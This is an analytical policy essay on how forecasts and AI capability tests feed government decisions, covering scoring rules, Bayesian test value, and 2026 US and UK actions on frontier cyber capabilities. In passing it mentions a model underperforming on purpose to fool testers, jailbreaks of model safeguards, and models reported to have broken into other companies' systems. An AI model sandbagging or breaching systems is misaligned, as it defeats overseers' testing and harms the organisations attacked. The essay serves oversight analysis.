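Most of the technology forecasts that have been studied did not include probabilities, so little is known about their calibration. Intelligence analysts sometimes do include probabilities. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, mainly about politics and security in the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were well calibrated and good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Senior analysts were better at this than junior ones.

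The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might give a 75 percent chance to events that happen 90 percent of the time, and a 25 percent chance to events that happen 10 percent of the time. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent made them more accurate.

Treating British forecasts about AI in the same way would be risky. If a minister had read the National Cyber Security Centre's "unlikely" for fully automated attacks as 15 percent instead of 30, the Brier score for the capability would have been 0.72 instead of 0.49. The Canadian analysts were forecasting familiar kinds of events in countries they had followed for years, and most of what they knew last year was still true, while knowledge about AI goes out of date much faster.

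Two Cold War estimates are closer to the problem of dangerous capabilities. On 20 September 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. The CIA's most probable date was almost four years too late, and its earliest date was about ten months too late.

About a decade later, American intelligence agencies made the opposite error. In February 1960 they projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961 they had cut their figure to between 10 and 25. The real number was apparently four, so the 1960 projection was at least 35 times too high.

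Analysts in 1949 underestimated what Soviet scientists could do. Analysts in 1960 were mostly right that Soviet industry could build large numbers of missiles, but they wrongly assumed that it would. The first model was huge and awkward to use, so the Soviet government chose to wait for better ones. A forecast of AI-driven attacks can also misjudge either what attackers are able to do or what they will choose to do, and evidence that helps prevent one error may not help prevent the other.

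In both cases a measurement corrected the forecast. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test on 3 September 1949, but scientists were still analysing it when the CIA issued its report more than two weeks later. Satellite photographs, which began in August 1960, did the most to lower the missile estimates. These cases are famous because the errors were so large, so they don't show how often intelligence agencies' weapons forecasts are wrong.

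### One set of forecasts, three scores

The average of these results, about two thirds, is meaningless because the studies count different things as correct. Suppose a ministry made ten forecasts in 2000, all for dates before 2020, and reviewers check them in 2020. Under the first rule below, a forecast gets full credit if it has at least partly come true. Under the second, a partial success gets half credit. Under the third, a forecast counts only if it came fully true within three years of the predicted date.

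| What had happened by 2020 | Forecasts | Any success counts | Half credit for partial success | Full and on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came fully true on time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Came fully true eight years late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Came partly true | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Did not come true | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 10 | 70% | 55% | 30% |

All three scores are correct. A research ministry checking whether it funded sensible projects could reasonably use the first, but an agency that must replace vulnerable equipment before a certain date needs the third.

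The scoring rule can also change which survey looks best, even when the verdicts on individual forecasts stay the same. If only full successes count, Japan's 1971 survey scores highest of the five, at 28 percent. If partial successes count too, the 1977 survey leads by a wide margin. The 1992 survey scores 10 percent when only full successes count, 39 percent when partial successes get half credit, and 68 percent when they get full credit.

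Easy questions raise the score under every scoring rule. If a laboratory has already shown that a device works, predicting that somebody will sell it within 20 years takes little foresight. To allow for this, evaluators can compare experts with a simple rule, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for its job projections. Japan's 70 percent has no such baseline. The rule "whatever works in a laboratory today will be on sale in 20 years" might have scored 65 percent, in which case the experts added very little, or 30 percent, in which case they were impressive.

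Forecast success rates leave out developments that the experts never thought to ask about. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched Japan's surveys for topics that mention AI by name. They found 14 in the 1992 survey, one in 2005 and none in 2010. In 2012, a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom.

### From decades to months

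The number of AI topics in Japan's surveys rose to 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. But the organisers choose the topics up to several years before they publish a survey, and the next survey follows about five years later. No panel could keep up with AI on that schedule, however good its members. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI can handle would double about 13 times between surveys.

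The old error rates may still be useful if forecasts are compared by the amount of change they cover instead of the number of years. If computer chips double in performance every two years, a 20-year forecast covers ten doublings. At AISI's rate, AI goes through ten doublings in 47 months. By this rough comparison, a four-year forecast of AI hacking covers about as much change as a 20-year forecast of chips, and a one-year forecast covers about as much as a five-year one. The finding that short forecasts are more accurate is therefore less reassuring for AI than it seems.

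The comparison doesn't hold for anything that depends on people and institutions. Hospitals don't replace their computers faster because AI has improved, and courts and power companies don't change at the pace of AISI's doubling time. Forecasts of how widely people will use AI, and of how much harm it will do, partly concern these slower processes, so the record of transport and mobile phone forecasts is more relevant to them than to forecasts of what a model can do. That record isn't encouraging, since some forecasts were too high and others too low.

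Forecasters can learn from their mistakes sooner in a fast-moving field. Japan had to wait until 1989 to find out how accurate its first survey had been, and by then many of the experts who answered it must have retired. Someone who forecasts the results of next year's hacking tests will know within months whether the forecast was right, and can try again.

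## How a measurement becomes a decision

Even an accurate test is useful to a government only if the result would change what the government does and arrives in time to act on. Such a result is a decision-relevant signal. Whether a test can produce one depends on its error rates, what officials believed beforehand, and what precautions cost.

### When a result changes the choice

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous after each result:

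- after a positive result, (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.07 / 0.16, or about 44 percent
- after a negative result, (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.84, or about 3.6 percent

Most of the models this test flags are safe, because there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause £1 billion of harm, and precautions would prevent all of it. Precautions are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is higher than the cost of the precautions divided by £1 billion.

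| Cost of precautions | Worthwhile above | After a positive result (44%) | After a negative result (3.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 million | 2% | Take them | Take them |
| £50 million | 5% | Take them | Skip them |
| £500 million | 50% | Skip them | Skip them |

The test result affects the decision only in the middle row. Without the test, officials would take precautions for every model, because 10 percent is above the 5 percent threshold, at a cost of £50 million per model. With the test, they take precautions only for the 16 percent of models that test positive, which costs an average of £8 million per model. The dangerous models they miss, 3 percent of all models, add an average of £30 million of expected harm per model. The total is £38 million, so the test is worth up to £12 million per model.

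In the top row, the test is worth nothing because following it would cost £33.2 million (£3.2 million in precautions and £30 million in expected harm), while taking precautions every time would cost £20 million.

The officials in the top row need a test that misses fewer dangerous models. Reducing false alarms would not help them, because even if the test never flagged a safe model, a negative result would still leave a 3.2 percent chance of danger. If the test instead caught at least 84 percent of dangerous models, a negative result would bring that chance below 2 percent, and they could safely skip the precautions. Better elicitation can therefore make a test useful to officials whose decision it would not otherwise have changed.

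In practice, officials would struggle to estimate these numbers, particularly the share of dangerous models that a test misses. But they can ask before a test begins what they would do after each result. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, they should change the test or spend the money on something else.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main American order on testing frontier models on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), cites no test result. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks, decides which models are capable enough to be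 "covered frontier models".

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are still building will qualify. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Legal thresholds based on compute can miss an efficient model, and a threshold based on tested ability avoids this. But the order covers only cyber capability, so a model that was very helpful to someone making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

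The length of the access period was disputed. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The length determines which tests testers can finish. AISI once spent two weeks just improving the instructions and tools for one model, which would have used up all 14 days. Thirty days is enough for a cyber range, where a run takes hours or days, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which involved novices and lasted eight weeks. Ninety days might have been barely enough for such a trial. Testers may get extra time, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public does.

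The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would give attackers a new target.

### The June suspension

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department separately told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 had been on general release for about a week.

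The evidence seems to have been thin. Cyber Daily reported that Anthropic said it understood the government had learned of one potential jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that officials had given the company only "verbal evidence". This is the company's account, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published its order.

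If that account is right, the jailbreak should have changed officials' minds very little. AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, so officials should have expected someone to find a jailbreak in this one too. For example, if testers could find a jailbreak in 95 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones, finding one would raise a 10 percent probability of danger to only 10.5 percent. Officials would have learned more from how long the jailbreak took to find and how much of the model's hacking ability it unlocked. An easy jailbreak that unlocked most of that ability would have been a good reason to act, because officials already knew that models of this class were good at hacking.

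The precaution also did more harm than its wording suggests. The NSA lost access to the latest version of Mythos, which it had been using, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government later let around 100 selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and moved to lift the controls altogether. Officials should want stronger evidence before imposing a restriction that takes a tool away from the government's own defenders.

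### A testing framework that nobody can read

Trump ordered the voluntary tests in June, and the administration finished them by the order's deadline of 1 August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The breaches therefore did not prompt the tests, but they may have made them more urgent.

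The White House did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

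A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has produced little so far. The non-profit Protect Democracy received 132 pages in September, nearly all redacted (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration agreed that month to produce records but then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

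*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system on 13 October, when it was still unpublished. That description conflicts with the text of the order, but a developer that remembers the June suspension may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

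Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a score above some level on the tests leads to a restriction, or whether officials look at the results and then decide on other grounds.

### The British warning of December 2026

Britain's clearest recent example came on 1 December, when AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning the same day. The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

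The test clearly affected when the NCSC spoke, but it is less clear whether it changed the agency's mind. Four weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had already warned of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. Martin reported that this warning relied on a different kind of evidence. Technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The agency therefore already put the probability of such a rise well above the level that justifies a warning, and it would probably not have withdrawn its earlier warning if both models had failed on Zero Energy.

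The result may have mattered more to the people the NCSC was advising. A company that had put off a costly change to its network might act on a specific demonstration after ignoring several general warnings. The NCSC could check this by asking organisations what they changed after the November warning and what they changed after 1 December.

### The request to pause cryptography research

That same week, American officials were reacting to a capability that no government test had revealed. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances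 in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

A cyber range probably would not have uncovered this, because it does not test whether a model can find a new flaw in the mathematics of encryption. The government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. Requiring companies to report such discoveries might therefore be more useful than adding another test, at least for capabilities that testers have not thought of.

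These findings also need a different kind of judgement than a test score does. Experts can check whether an attack on an encryption method works, so there may be little doubt that the capability exists. However, it is uncertain whether a pause would reduce the harm. A pause would give defenders time to replace vulnerable encryption, but that usually takes years, and other developers may find the same weaknesses sooner. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

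This is a strong argument against relying on a long pause at two companies, but a weaker one against restricting access to the details of an attack until defenders have had some time to prepare. Such restrictions have much smaller downsides, and the companies say they already impose them.

### Limits on what CAISI publishes

Other obstacles arise after a test produces a useful result. In June 2026 the administration reportedly limited public reports from CAISI, the American testing centre. In July, NIST, the centre's parent agency, still published the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI had carried out with AISI.

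Kimi K3 is Chinese, as are the DeepSeek and GLM models in CAISI's other public assessments. The July report is therefore consistent with either a halt to reports about American models or a rule that officials must approve each report. A halt would only reduce what the public learns about American models. Under an approval rule, officials could publish the results that suited them and hold back the rest, so readers would have reason to doubt even an accurate report.

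Under either kind of limit, the government can still use the results itself. But both make decisions harder for everyone else, such as a hospital choosing how quickly to replace old software, a state legislature drafting a law, or an allied government without its own testing team.

### The dispute over who tests first

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from AISI, which would have put American testers first. It soon reversed the request, which restored British access but may not have settled the rule for future models. In October, Conner still listed whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments as an open question.

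There are reasonable arguments for giving the United States government access to a model before other governments. Each additional government with early access is another possible source of leaks about the model. The companies and their computers are also mostly in the United States, so American officials are best placed to stop a release.

The cost is the loss of a second opinion before release, which can be worth more than it seems. In the example with invented numbers, one negative result left a 3.6 percent chance of danger. If a second team with the same error rates also gets a negative result, and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, the chance falls to

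(0.10 × 0.30²) / (0.10 × 0.30² + 0.90 × 0.90²) ≈ 1.2%

That is below the 2 percent threshold, so officials can use two mediocre tests together to reach a decision that they could not reach with either one alone. If one result is positive and the other negative, the probability is about 21 percent, and officials would take the precautions.

The American and British teams' mistakes would not be fully independent. The teams may use similar prompts and token limits, and a model that underperforms on purpose could fool both. A second test would be most useful if the second team designed it separately and the two compared results only afterwards.

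Testing in sequence would also delay British results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only days before its launch, so if it had needed to wait for an American review that lasted until release, it could not have tested the model beforehand.

### Results that arrive after release

The public learned of the Zero Energy result 18 days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, when the model had already been released. The NCSC may well have known earlier, since it had helped with the range.

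Whether a test result comes too late depends on the decision. A company can still use a late result to speed up its security updates, and a government can still restrict a closed model, as the June suspension showed. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a test that finishes afterwards can only help people prepare.

A government could therefore set its testing deadlines based on how easily a release can be reversed. Tests of open-weight models should finish before publication, even if that means using a faster but less precise test. For a closed model, a slower test may be worth waiting for if the government can act on the result and the harm is unlikely to happen in the first few weeks. Early harm is more of a concern with cyberattacks, which can begin on the day of release, than with a biological attack that would take months of laboratory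 work.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

The best reason to keep a test secret is to stop developers from training on its tasks. The tasks in an NSA benchmark may also use unfixed vulnerabilities or reveal which methods the agency considers important. Detailed results can help attackers choose a model and decide how much computing time to buy.

These arguments for secrecy apply to the tasks and some of the results, but not to the whole framework. Without releasing any tasks, the government could publish what it measures, roughly where the threshold lies, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it. Developers could try to score just below even a rough threshold, but that is a smaller problem if they cannot see the test.

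Publication makes mistakes easier to find. Because AISI disclosed the configuration error in Zero Energy, readers know that the result is weak evidence of whether the model could break in from outside. If a classified test had the same fault, an official might see only that the model had passed. The people best able to notice the problem would often be outside the government and never see the test.

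The American scheme has few internal checks to make up for this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. It also gives a company that has seen the framework a commercial advantage, because it can prepare while a smaller rival has to guess.

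The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently. Their staff already handle classified work, and the centres do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

This would keep the tasks secret and let a second group of experts review the judgement. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent than a university or a foreign institute. The Federation considers the added delay manageable, but the order allows at most 30 days of access, and handing over a model or reviewing a report would use up days that could be spent testing.
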